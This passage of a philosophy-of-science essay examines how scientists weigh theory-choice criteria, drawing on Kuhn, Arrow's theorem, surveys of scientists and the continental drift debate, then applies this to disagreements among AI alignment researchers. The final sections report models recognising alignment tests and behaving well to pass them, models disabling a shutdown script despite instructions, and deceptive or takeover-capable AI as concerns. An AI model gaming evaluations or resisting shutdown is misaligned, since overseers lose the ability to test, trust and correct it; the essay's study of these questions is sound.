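They do need to agree on that, and Kuhn thought they often interpret the criteria differently. Schindler answers by splitting an ambiguous criterion in two, so that the number of kinds of things a theory assumes is counted separately from the number of things. This removes the ambiguity but makes dominance rarer. If each of five criteria were a fair coin toss between two theories, one or the other would win all five 1 time in 16. With six criteria, one would win them all 1 time in 32. Real criteria aren't independent coin tosses, since a theory that is good in one way is often good in others, but each extra criterion gives the weaker theory another chance to beat the stronger one on at least one criterion.

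### Newton, Copernicus and the moving continents

Schindler thinks that dominance does occur, and gives the example of Isaac Newton's physics over that of René Descartes, who explained motion by bodies pushing on one another. Schindler writes that Newton's theory surely scored higher on any criterion one can think of.

Some of Newton's contemporaries could name a criterion by which Descartes's theory was better than his. Gottfried Leibniz and Christiaan Huygens objected that Newton let bodies attract each other across empty space without saying how, which clashed with the widespread view that matter acts only by contact. Descartes's theory also explained why the planets all circle the sun in the same direction, by saying that a whirlpool of fine matter carries them around, and Newton's laws did not. Newton's theory was far ahead on accuracy and scope, but it became dominant, with no criterion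 favoring Descartes, only after physicists stopped insisting on contact. Judging the two theories by later standards can easily make Newton's look dominant from the start, because scientists learned those standards partly from his theory.

As Schindler acknowledges, Copernicus's theory didn't dominate, because it conflicted with the physics of the time. Newton later removed the conflict by explaining motion on earth and in the heavens with the same laws.

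That was in 1687, nearly a century and a half after Copernicus published. But few leading astronomers still rejected the moving earth by the middle of the seventeenth century, after Kepler's improvements and the invention of the telescope. Astronomers did not wait for the theory to win on every criterion. This is unsurprising given the toy example, in which a theory with a large lead on one criterion attracts nearly everyone despite a small deficit on another.

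Laudan and Laudan tested their own version of the idea on continental drift. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* explains that, in their version, scientists differ in how strict their standards are. Some accept a theory once it explains the known facts, while others wait until it has successfully predicted something new. A theory that passes the strictest test satisfies everyone, so the community then agrees on it.

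The timing of geologists' agreement on continental drift fits this account well. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Some geologists supported him, but most rejected the idea. In the 1950s, measurements of magnetism in old rocks converted a few more people. The idea of sea-floor spreading then led to the prediction that magnetic stripes on the two sides of an ocean ridge should mirror each other. In April 1966, researchers presented strikingly symmetrical measurements from the Pacific. These came from Walter Pitman at Lamont, the laboratory whose researchers had preferred models without spreading. A prediction about how the crust moves along fractures between ridges also succeeded that November. By the spring of 1967, American opinion was rapidly reversing.

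In *Philosophers Adrift?*, Kaiser (1993) denies that this history supports the Laudans' model. In Kaiser's view, geologists with the same standards could still disagree because they used different theories to interpret observations. Much of the early evidence depended heavily on the observer, and specialists in one field had trouble assessing results from another. More precise measurements could then bring geologists to agree even if their standards had never differed.

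The magnetic evidence of the 1950s fits Kaiser's account. The argument from that evidence was long and relied on untested assumptions about the earth's past magnetic field, so even a geologist who didn't require a successful prediction could reject it. Both accounts may be partly right, and the timing can't distinguish between them, because the 1966 measurements were unusually clear and also confirmed a prediction.

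Plate tectonics also wasn't better than its rivals on every criterion. Critics had attacked Wegener's theory of continental drift for lacking a plausible mechanism, but geologists accepted plate tectonics while the force that moves the plates was still unknown. Either the critics cared less about a mechanism than they said, or the rest of the evidence outweighed the lack of one.

### Agreeing for different reasons

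D'Agostino points out that scientists can agree on a theory for different reasons, and so remain able to disagree later. If they could agree only by giving their criteria the same weights, each agreement would remove the variation that spreads the community's risk.

Suppose Ann gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and simplicity 0.2, and Ben does the reverse. A new theory scores 0.3 higher than the old one on accuracy and 0.2 higher on simplicity. Ann rates the new theory 0.28 higher overall, mostly because of its accuracy, while Ben rates it 0.22 higher, mostly because of its simplicity. Both adopt it without either having to persuade the other about what makes a theory good.

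Years later, a third theory appears that is 0.2 simpler than the one they share but 0.3 less accurate. It scores 0.20 lower than the shared theory on Ann's weights and 0.10 higher on Ben's, so Ann stays and Ben switches. If they had already agreed to weigh the two criteria equally, the third theory would have scored 0.05 lower for both of them, and nobody would have worked on it.

With three people, it can matter whether a community decides about the reasons or about the theory. Suppose each person accepts a theory only if it is both accurate enough and simple enough:

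| | Accurate enough? | Simple enough? | Accept the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members of a three-person committee think a theory is accurate enough, and most think it is simple enough, but two of the three reject it. If the committee voted separately on accuracy and simplicity and accepted any theory that passed both votes, it would accept this one despite the majority's opposition.

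A majority can also accept a theory when a majority rejects each reason for it. If either accuracy or simplicity is enough for acceptance, and Ann finds the theory only accurate, Ben finds it only simple and Cara finds it neither, then two of the three accept it, but only one accepts it for its accuracy and only one for its simplicity. A textbook that gave either virtue as the community's reason for accepting the theory would be wrong about most of the community.

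Scientists don't normally vote on reasons, and D'Agostino's point suggests that they shouldn't try to. But differences in how they weigh criteria may shrink once the community agrees on a theory. Students learn from the successful theory what a good theory looks like, often along with a standard account of why it won, and they may weigh criteria more similarly than the scientists who chose it did.

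### Arrow's theorem and the criteria as voters

We have assumed so far that each scientist can combine the criteria into an overall judgment. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asks whether this is possible. When Kuhn said there was no neutral algorithm for choosing theories, he meant that many were acceptable and there was no way to single out the right one. Okasha raises the possibility that no algorithm is acceptable.

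The argument borrows from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 studied how a society could combine its members' rankings of some options into one social ranking. Okasha puts the criteria in the place of the voters and the theories in the place of the options. One ranking orders the theories by accuracy, another by simplicity, and so on, and the scientist needs a rule that turns these into an overall ranking. Arrow's four conditions become:

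- Unrestricted domain: the rule works however the criteria rank the theories.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it is better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always decides the overall order when it favors one theory over another.

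Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority rule illustrates the problem. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so majority rule produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two theories, as in most of Kuhn's examples. Okasha doesn't think this solves the problem, because scientists often compare more than two, such as the many models of climate change. Letting accuracy decide whenever theories differ in accuracy would satisfy the other three conditions, but it would favor theories that overfit the data.

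Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, which is to use more information than rankings contain. A ranking records that one theory is simpler than another, but not by how much. If scientists can measure how large the differences are and compare them across criteria, acceptable rules exist. Choosing by weighted totals, as in the toy example, is a rule of this kind.

Kuhn may not be able to use this solution. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, points out that Kuhn thought scientists in historically important cases have only rankings to go on. Morreau argues that they can manage with rankings, because the condition of unrestricted domain makes no sense for theories. A voter could have preferred a different candidate, but a theory that is simpler than another could not have been less simple and remained the same theory. Since some rankings can't occur,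 there is no reason to demand a rule that works for them.

Morreau illustrates this with an invented science that has seven theories and two criteria, fit to the data and simplicity. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so an unrestricted domain would contain 47,293², or about 2.2 billion, pairs of rankings (one by fit, one by simplicity). In the example, the simplicity ranking is fixed and only 511 sets of data are possible, so at most 511 pairs can occur.

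In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha calls this a "well-taken criticism" but says it doesn't remove the threat. Arrow's conditions can also conflict on much smaller domains, and Morreau had not shown that they are compatible when one ranking is fixed and another can vary. Okasha adds that some approaches have no fixed criterion. Bayesians, for example, judge theories by how probable they were before the evidence and by how probable they make the evidence, and neither ranking is fixed.

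Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, reports that the other three conditions are compatible as long as the fixed criterion doesn't rank all the theories equally. For instance, a scientist could divide the theories into a simple group and a complicated group, place every simple theory above every complicated one, and use accuracy to rank the theories within the simple group.

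Morreau is therefore right that an acceptable rule can exist, but Nguyen proves that such rules are quite limited. Among any three theories, either the fixed criterion alone decides the order of at least two of them, or some other single criterion decides the order of all three. Nguyen thinks this can be reasonable in science, since the rule above keeps absurdly complicated theories at the bottom however well they fit the data. But using such a rule isn't much like Kuhn's picture of scientists weighing a gain in accuracy against a loss of simplicity. To do that, they need some idea of how large the gain and loss are.

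This debate is about how one scientist can combine several criteria. Schindler observes that Okasha's framework doesn't represent the preferences of different scientists. If Okasha's worry is justified, even a scientist working alone has no acceptable way to rank three theories. If Morreau is right, acceptable rules exist, but it doesn't follow that there is only one or that two scientists will use the same one, so Ann and Ben can each have a coherent rule and still choose different theories.

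If one theory beats all the others on every criterion, all scientists whose rules satisfy the weak Pareto condition will rank it first, however else their rules differ. They don't need to combine their rankings into one for the whole community, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of agreement.

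## Evidence on how far scientists' criteria differ

Kuhn's argument assumes that scientists interpret and weigh the criteria differently. His evidence was a handful of historical episodes, most of them famous disputes, where one would expect disagreement anyway. Researchers have since looked for such differences among ordinary scientists by surveying them and searching their publications.

### Asking scientists what they value

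Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about theoretical virtues, philosophers' usual name for criteria like Kuhn's. All three groups ranked the virtues in a very similar order. Schindler concludes that theory choice is much more determinate than some philosophers have suggested.

When judging simplicity, all three groups also cared more about syntactic parsimony, which means having few and concise basic principles, than about ontological parsimony, which means assuming few kinds of things. An ambiguous criterion divides scientists less if most of them interpret it the same way. In a preprint of the study, Schindler (2021) adds that all three groups treated a theory's power to unify phenomena as separate from its simplicity. Kuhn defined simplicity as bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected, so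 his criterion of simplicity may combine two separate criteria.

Social scientists in particular, unlike philosophers, thought simplicity was a reason to believe a theory. Two people who rank simplicity equally high can therefore use it differently, one to decide what to believe and the other only to decide what to work on.

If scientists ranked the criteria in the same order, Kuhn's mechanism could still divide them between theories, but in fewer cases. In the toy example with two criteria, anyone who ranks accuracy above simplicity gives it a weight of more than 0.5. Suppose twenty such scientists have weights spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. When Theory 1 leads by 0.3 on accuracy and trails by 0.2 on simplicity, all of them choose it. When its lead on accuracy falls to 0.1, thirteen choose Theory 1 and seven choose Theory 2.

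A shared ranking can also settle cases that dominance leaves open. Theory A in the earlier table didn't dominate Theory C, because C was simpler. A's total score minus C's is 0.2w₁ − 0.2w₂ + 0.4w₃, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights for accuracy, simplicity and scope. This is positive whenever w₁ is greater than w₂, so everyone who ranks accuracy above simplicity prefers A. Schindler is right that this kind of agreement makes choices more determinate.

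But groups with the same average can differ in how much their members disagree. Suppose six members of a group of ten give accuracy a weight of 0.9 and the other four give it 0.2. The average is 0.62, and the group as a whole ranks accuracy above simplicity. A second group whose members all give accuracy 0.62 has the same average. With the threshold at 0.4, the first group splits six to four and the second is unanimous.

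Kuhn's argument depends on how much criteria differ among scientists working on the same problem. Similar averages for natural and social scientists are weak evidence that those differences are either small or large. Scientists may also rank the virtues one way in a questionnaire and apply them another way when judging a theory they have worked on for ten years. And they sometimes disagree about which theory is worth pursuing, which a ranking of reasons to accept a theory may not capture.

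### Counting the virtues in print

Mizrahi, in *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, looked instead at what scientists write. A few quotations picked out by philosophers, such as a scientist praising a theory for its simplicity, may not be typical, so Mizrahi searched JSTOR, a large database of academic journals and books, for publications in nine subjects. The search covered Kuhn's five criteria as well as testability and ad hocness, which is the fault of being contrived to rescue a theory from a particular problem.

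Mizrahi counted the publications in each subject where a word such as "simple", "elegant" or "parsimony" appeared within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model", then divided by the number of publications in that subject that used "theory", "hypothesis" or "model" at all. No single virtue reached 30 percent for models, 20 percent for theories or 15 percent for hypotheses in any subject. The table gives the virtue that scientists named most often in each of five subjects.

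| Subject | Near "theory" | Near "hypothesis" | Near "model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Simplicity, 19% | Simplicity, 7% | Simplicity, 26% |
| Astronomy | Simplicity, 6% | Consistency, 6% | Accuracy, 23% |
| Biological sciences | Simplicity, 3% | Consistency, 9% | Simplicity and accuracy, 12% each |
| Psychology | Consistency, 6% | Consistency, 11% | Accuracy, 11% |
| Anthropology | Simplicity, 2% | Simplicity, 3% | Simplicity, 5% |

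Scientists in every subject rarely mentioned fruitfulness. Accuracy appeared near "theory" in less than 7 percent of the relevant publications, which Mizrahi finds surprising given how much philosophers emphasize it.

Some of these figures probably reflect stock phrases. Scientists often write that their results "are consistent with the hypothesis" when they mean that a prediction came out right, which Kuhn would have called accuracy rather than consistency. The word "fit" near "model" often comes from a routine statistical report, and an author who writes "simplified model" may mean a crude approximation.

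The low percentages are also weak evidence that the criteria don't matter. Mizrahi reasons that if virtues guide scientists' choices, scientists should mention them often in print, but grants that scientists may follow them without mentioning them. Papers that build theories may also mention virtues more than papers that test theories. On Kuhn's account, most research is normal science, in which nobody is choosing between theories, so the criteria that led scientists to adopt a theory may go unmentioned in later papers that use it.

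Based on these counts, physicists seem to talk about simplicity more than anthropologists do, but even perfect counts for each discipline couldn't show whether two physicists in the same specialty weigh it differently.

### Psychologists' positions and their cognitive traits

Kuhn traced scientists' different judgments partly to personality. Sulik, Rim and colleagues examined this kind of variation within psychology in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* (2025). They emailed 278,692 addresses of people who had published in psychology journals, and 7,973 researchers completed their survey.

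Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their positions on sixteen disputed themes. These included how well rational self-interest explains human behavior, whether personality is largely stable throughout life, and whether things like short-term memory really exist or are just theoretical constructs. On every theme, some respondents chose 0 and others chose 100. Answers varied a lot even where most respondents leaned the same way. For example, average agreement with the self-interest view was 27.7, with a standard deviation of 24.3. Respondents tended to fall into two camps on the stability of personality and the reality of constructs.

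Sulik and colleagues picked themes they expected to divide psychologists, so the answers don't show how divided the field is in general. But the answers do show wide differences between individuals, which a comparison of group averages can miss.

The survey also included questionnaires about cognitive traits. These included tolerance of ambiguity (roughly, how much someone enjoys problems that lack a clear structure or solution), the need for order and planning, and the vividness of a person's mental images. Earlier research had found that cognitive scientists' views on whether mental images play a real part in thinking were related to how vivid their own images were. Sulik and colleagues wanted to know whether similar links existed throughout a whole field.

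Many links appeared, but nearly all were weak. Tolerance of ambiguity was linked to the broadest range of views. Its strongest link was with the self-interest view (standardized β = −0.181). Respondents one standard deviation more tolerant of ambiguity rated that view 0.181 standard deviations lower, or about 4 points on the slider. They were also less likely to think that constructs such as working memory really exist (−0.154) or that computers are a useful analogy for the mind (−0.132), and more likely to favor explanations that combine several mental processes (0.122).

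The correlation of −0.181 between psychologists' tolerance of ambiguity and their agreement with the self-interest view accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in that agreement. If both followed a bell curve, about 44 percent of the more ambiguity-tolerant half of psychologists would agree with the view more than average, compared with 56 percent of the other half. The correlation was among the strongest between any trait and any theme, and the weakest statistically significant ones were about 0.04.

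Sulik and colleagues give good reasons to think that the links, though small, are real. The same themes clustered together whether they grouped them by respondents' methods or traits, which would be odd if the results were noise. Much larger effects would also be hard to believe. An earlier study found correlations of 0.28 to 0.38 between personality and scientists' general outlook, but its subjects ranged from physicists to anthropologists, and psychologists usually differ less from one another than scientists from such different fields do.

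Psychologists' research methods predicted their positions better. For example, those who used brain imaging rated the importance of the social environment roughly 12 points lower than those who didn't, or about half a standard deviation.

### How much the traits add

Researchers' traits might correlate with their positions only because both correlate with their fields. For example, people who enjoy ambiguity may tend to become social psychologists and then learn the views common in that field. To check this, Sulik and colleagues compared respondents in pairs (nearly 32 million in all). They tested whether people with similar traits held similar positions even after accounting for similarities in their research areas, methods and topics.

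Traits did help predict whether two psychologists agree. Their coefficient was 0.0218, about half that of methods, the best predictor (0.0455), and nearly as large as that of research areas (0.0264). The coefficient for topics was 0.0076. All four coefficients are small, so even knowing that two psychologists use similar methods is a poor guide to whether they agree.

The controls may make traits look less or more important than they are. If tolerance of ambiguity leads someone to choose interviews over brain scans, controlling for method removes part of the trait's influence. But areas and methods describe someone's training only crudely. Two social psychologists who both use surveys may have had supervisors with opposite views, and the effect of that difference could be mistaken for an effect of traits.

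What scientists work on matters more for spreading risk than where they place themselves on a survey slider. Sulik and colleagues linked the survey responses to the publications of respondents who consented, between about 5,700 and 6,800 people depending on the measure. They compared respondents' co-authors, the wording of their titles and abstracts, and the literature they cited. The table gives the coefficients, and the last two columns also control for co-authorship.

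| Similarity between two researchers in | Co-authors | Titles and abstracts | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research area | 0.1224 | 0.0970 | 0.2992 |
| Methods | 0.0986 | 0.0837 | 0.2671 |
| Topics | 0.0393 | 0.0476 | 0.1099 |
| Positions on the sixteen themes | 0.0146 | 0.0166 | 0.0337 |
| Cognitive traits | 0.0061 | 0.0069 | 0.0031 |

For citations, the coefficient for traits is about one hundredth of the coefficient for research area, and the coefficient for positions is about a ninth of it. So psychologists who disagree about the big questions do somewhat different work, but differences in cognitive traits predict very little further difference once area and method are fixed. If personality spreads a community's risk in psychology, it probably does so mostly by influencing which area and methods people choose.

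These results fit Kuhn's idea that personality influences scientific judgment, but he thought it affected how scientists apply the criteria. Sulik and colleagues didn't ask how much simplicity or accuracy should count. A few of their themes come close, such as whether mathematical models are important for progress in psychology, but others are ordinary claims about people, such as whether personality is stable.

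The survey recorded traits and positions at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A trait could work through a criterion if, for example, someone who dislikes ambiguity gives simplicity more weight and so favors the tidy assumption that people pursue their own interests. But they might also have read different studies and think the assumption is more accurate, or their graduate education might have taught them both to like tidy theories and to think of themselves as orderly. The traits may not be fixed, either. In the study that validated the ambiguity scale, people's scores six months apart had a correlation of only 0.63.

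The survey also doesn't show that the variation helps psychology. Sulik and colleagues worry that the variation may slow or stall the resolution of disputes, and that powerful researchers could keep a weak theory alive because it suits their intuitions. They think the field might do better if people with different traits spread out over more topics and methods. But some of them would then have to do research they consider unsuitable or illogical.

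About 3 percent of the people contacted completed the survey, and those who did had published more, and more recently, than those who didn't. Sulik and colleagues expect to find similar patterns in other fields. But they chose psychology partly because it is pluralistic, so the differences may well be smaller elsewhere.

### What made geologists take sides on continental drift

Historians can follow scientists through a dispute to its end, which a survey can't do. In *It Isn’t The Thought That Counts*, the philosopher Solomon uses historical work on continental drift to examine what led geologists to take one side or the other.

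The evidence on continental drift was inconclusive for decades after Wegener proposed it, so the reasonable conclusion was that both drift and its rivals deserved work. Yet geologists tended to take sides rather than remain undecided.

Scientists who favored continental drift tended to have done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere, or to be interested in explaining mountains by sideways movements of the continents. Its opponents followed a tradition, associated with Charles Lyell, of explaining the earth by gradual change. Many were also impressed by the prestige and mathematical sophistication of Harold Jeffreys, who argued against drift.

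Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, had worked in the Southern Hemisphere and was also influenced by a lecture on mountain building by the president of the Geological Society of London. He studied radioactivity, which heats the inside of the earth, and continental drift offered a way for the heat to escape. In 1944 Holmes published a textbook that explained drift by slow currents beneath the crust. It became the standard English-language textbook outside the United States, and the young British scientists who later developed much of plate tectonics learned from it. Solomon concludes that the division of effort was fruitful, although it didn't come from impartial reasoning.

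Solomon uses the term "decision vector" for anything that influences the direction of a scientist's choice. She intends the term to be neutral, unlike "bias", because the same influence can help science in one situation and harm it in another. Ambition, for example, can make a scientist work harder or commit fraud.

Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, explain that Solomon divides the influences on scientists' theory choices into two kinds. Empirical decision vectors make scientists prefer theories with empirical success, such as correct predictions or explanations of known facts. They include a preference for theories with vivid supporting data, because such theories have at least some data behind them. All other influences are non-empirical decision vectors, including competitiveness, peer pressure and deference to authority. Solomon also counts elegance and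 simplicity as non-empirical, although simplicity is one of Kuhn's five criteria.

Some of the influences on the geologists fit Kuhn's scheme. Holmes's preference for a theory that helped with a problem in his own specialty could count as a judgment about scope. But fieldwork in southern Africa gave geologists firsthand knowledge of particular evidence, which is different from giving accuracy more weight, and deference to Jeffreys isn't a criterion for judging theories. Two geologists who weighted the criteria identically could have taken opposite sides because one had worked in Africa and the other in Scotland.

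Differences in weightings alone also poorly explain the order in which specialists accepted drift in the 1960s. Scientists who studied magnetism in ancient rocks tended to accept it first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers (who study layers of rock) and finally continental geologists. People were more easily convinced by data they had produced themselves, data from their own specialty, or data they had seen in a striking conference presentation. Some researchers at Lamont, including Heirtzler, resisted because their own results had at first seemed to count against drift.

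Much of this is compatible with Kuhn's argument, because a division of effort spreads risk whatever causes it. But the cause affects how long the division lasts. If geologists disagree because they know different evidence, sharing the evidence may end the disagreement. If half a community follows one authority, that half may switch all at once when the authority does. Differences in how scientists weight their criteria can outlast both kinds of change.

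### When the influences are well distributed

Solomon doesn't think that these influences automatically divide a community well. In her words, there is "no invisible hand of reason".

Genetics is her example of a poor distribution. Early in the twentieth century, Mendelian geneticists couldn't explain how cells with the same chromosomes develop into different types, so many embryologists doubted that the chromosomes controlled everything. Some European biologists studied the rest of the cell instead. In France, one motive was to compete with the dominant American geneticists. Boris Ephrussi's work came out of this French tradition and later proved vital for understanding how cells regulate their genes.

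But most of the pressures favored the Mendelian side, which had institutional and industrial support in the United States. The community was slow to accept Ruth Sager's work on inheritance outside the cell nucleus and McClintock's work on interactions between genes. It lost some of Tracy Sonneborn's work on inheritance altogether. The same sorts of influence had divided geologists productively, but in genetics they left one side with too little attention.

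Solomon's standard for a good distribution applies when rival theories have different empirical successes and none has them all. As Rolin and Wray set it out, it has two parts:

- Empirical decision vectors should favor each theory in proportion to its empirical successes.
- Non-empirical decision vectors should favor equally all the theories that have some empirical success.

Suppose one theory has six successes and its rival has three that the first lacks. Influences such as vivid data should favor the first theory two to one, while influences such as prestige and simplicity should favor the two equally. If the first theory is also simpler and has the most famous supporters, the community needs something to draw scientists to the second. Solomon suggests targeted grants and prizes, or conferences that give neglected work more exposure.

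Unlike Kitcher's calculation of the best split, this standard does not account for how many people are available or how much each of them helps. It also gives a new theory no support, however promising it looks, until the theory has had some empirical success.

Rolin and Wray doubt that anyone could apply the standard, because policymakers can't identify the influences they are supposed to balance. This is a serious problem. Historians can use Holmes's publications to argue, decades later, about why he favored drift. A funding agency would have to work out the motives of hundreds of living scientists, some of whom don't know their own, and then decide how much peer pressure equals a given amount of elegance.

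Rolin and Wray also object to how little Solomon asks of individual scientists, who need only work on a theory with some empirical success. Non-empirical influences sometimes help a community, but that doesn't show that scientists have no obligation to examine the influences on their own choices. Rolin and Wray think a scientist whose choice is challenged should have to defend it. This requirement needn't eliminate the differences that spread risk, since people on both sides of a dispute may have good defenses.

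Solomon sets a much stricter standard for agreement, which a community should reach only when one theory has all the empirical successes available in its domain. She thinks plate tectonics met this standard in the 1960s. By then it had succeeded in every relevant specialty, so geologists who overvalued their own specialty's data still arrived at the same theory.

The historian Naomi Oreskes replies in *The devil is in the (historical) details* that arguably no theory, not even plate tectonics, has ever met this standard. She also objects that Solomon praises dissent without considering how people have used it politically, for example to challenge the evidence that human activity is warming the planet. If a community waited to agree on a theory until it had every available success, such challenges would have a long time to take effect.

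## How alignment researchers' standards of good research differ

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Many alignment researchers worry mainly about systems more capable than today's, which nobody can test yet. The field also has no agreed sign of success, whereas the chemists in Kitcher's example would know when they had found their molecule's structure.

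Tests on existing systems can also mislead. When the AI company Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a research team at Google DeepMind, explains that the model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that went with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

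Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary product failures won't force anyone to solve it before it's too late.

Researchers therefore have to judge approaches by indirect signs, some of which resemble Kuhn's criteria. An approach may work well on present systems (accuracy), apply to very different future ones (scope), be simple, or open up new research (fruitfulness). The resemblance is loose, because Kuhn was discussing theories and alignment approaches are mostly research programs, but researchers still have to decide how much each sign should count.

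### Why a forecast can look like a weighting

Suppose an experimental program is worth 0.6 if future AI systems resemble today's and 0.1 if they don't, while a theoretical program is worth 0.3 either way. A researcher who thinks the probability of resemblance is s prefers the experimental program when 0.6s + 0.1(1 − s) > 0.3, which simplifies to s > 0.4. This is the same threshold as in the toy example about accuracy and simplicity, except that it now applies to a probability instead of a weight.

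Two researchers who want the same things from research can therefore make opposite choices because one puts s at 0.7 and the other at 0.2. Another two might agree that s is 0.5 and still choose differently. One who values success equally whether or not future systems are familiar would choose experiments, which score 0.35 to theory's 0.30. The other might think success matters twice as much when future systems are unfamiliar, perhaps because those systems would be more dangerous, and would then choose theory, which scores 0.45 to experiments' 0.40.

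Evidence about future systems could end the first disagreement by making the two forecasts agree. The second pair already share a forecast. More evidence would make them choose the same program only if it moved s below 0.4 or above about 0.57. Even then, they would disagree about how much the unfamiliar case matters.

Knowing what a researcher would do if the forecast changed helps to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. The participants in three long-running disputes have said enough to answer this in part.

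### Theory first, or learning by iteration

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which long specialized in alignment theory. In 2021 he debated the difficulty of alignment with Christiano and another researcher, Richard Ngo. In *AGI Ruin*, his long 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that he would settle for an AI that carried out one crucial engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. In his view, almost all of the difficulty lies in getting the risk below near-certainty.

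The argument for working out the problems in advance is that early successes may not carry over to later systems. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* describes a kind of problem that is easy to solve if people foresee it, but whose early forms can be fixed without a general solution. People fix what they can see, and the fix fails later on a more capable system. If that system is powerful enough to take control, nobody gets to try again. MIRI's Nate Soares added in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that hardly anyone seemed to be working on the hard parts.

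Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build and study toy versions of alignment failures, including AI systems that behave well only to deceive their overseers. He also expects developers to train AI systems continuously as they become more capable, so alignment methods needn't keep working through one drastic jump in capability. He thinks that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

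*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021) starts from the observation that AI systems had met several grand challenges, such as chess, while being far less general than people had expected. If that pattern continued, AI might do a lot of useful work before it became dangerously general.

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano seems to be about criteria. Yudkowsky seems to care about whether a theory's scope extends to future systems, and Christiano about whether it is accurate on systems that people can study now. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy described two camps along these lines. "Prosers" value experiments and solving problems in the lab, while "Poets" value theory and solving problems on paper before they appear.

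But Kosoy also observes that several of the disagreements follow from one about how suddenly AI will improve. Yudkowsky rejected the label of Poet in a comment on the review. He doesn't think solutions on paper will work either, and wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before it continues. He objects to experiments because he predicts that systems weak enough to be safe won't show how dangerous ones behave. Christiano accepts that some of the highest-level questions will need unusually careful reasoning because experiments won't settle them. The two men seem to differ less in their criteria for good research than in what they expect to happen.

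Kosoy is a better example of someone with a different standard. Kosoy expects advanced AI to take longer than either of them does, and is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but still prefers theory. One reason is that experiments are more useful when there is a theory to help interpret them and extend their results. A different forecast of when advanced AI will arrive would probably not change Kosoy's preference. But Kosoy also thinks a fairly sudden takeoff is plausible, so forecasts may explain some of it.

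Even a purely factual disagreement can last too long. In an earlier exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky said he was nervous about whether they could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". Geologists could wait for the magnetic measurements of 1966 because nothing terrible would happen in the meantime. If the decisive evidence about alignment comes from the first dangerous system, a disagreement about forecasts may last as long as one about criteria.

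By late 2025, Ngo was defending the search for deep understanding. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he complained that much of the field had a "marginalist" mindset and wasn't trying to do work that could solve misalignment. He doubted that people can predict how the most important breakthroughs will turn out to be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have planned theirs by asking what would be useful within ten years. He disagreed with Yudkowsky and others who had given up on fundamental progress of this kind.

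One reply was that some people do think modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that nearly all progress in the world comes from such improvements. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had similarly written in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that science usually works by iterative experimentation, though he also found it embarrassing that the field had no better plan. Evidence bears on these claims about how research makes progress, but the history of science contains both Newton's mechanics and thousands of small improvements in engineering, so each side can find plenty of examples.

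Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about deep questions also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous, so a fruitful line of alignment research could do harm. Kuhn's scientists didn't face this problem. Two alignment researchers might agree about how much new work a theory will generate but disagree about whether that counts for or against it.

### Understanding a network, or using what works

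Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out, from a neural network's internal activity, how it produces its answers. Their most ambitious goal is a complete account of how a network works. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the most ambitious version he had once hoped for was probably dead. At the end of that year, his team announced that it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

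Under the new approach, a researcher chooses a goal that matters for safety, finds a measurable proxy task on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. The team was persuaded partly by its experience with sparse autoencoders, which are tools that try to break a network's activity down into separate, recognizable concepts. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved their technical scores, but couldn't tell what the scores meant. It learned more when it made a prediction about a task. It expected detectors built from these concepts to cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. The tools were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

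In another case, AI models sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and guessed that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish its math problems and accept the shutdown. Once the team added to the instructions that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to study its internals.

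Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that researchers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Understanding is also more likely to carry over to future AI systems, which Gao thinks will probably look very different from current models. Gao compared gaining this understanding to switching from debugging a program by printing a few values to using a tool that shows everything the program is doing.

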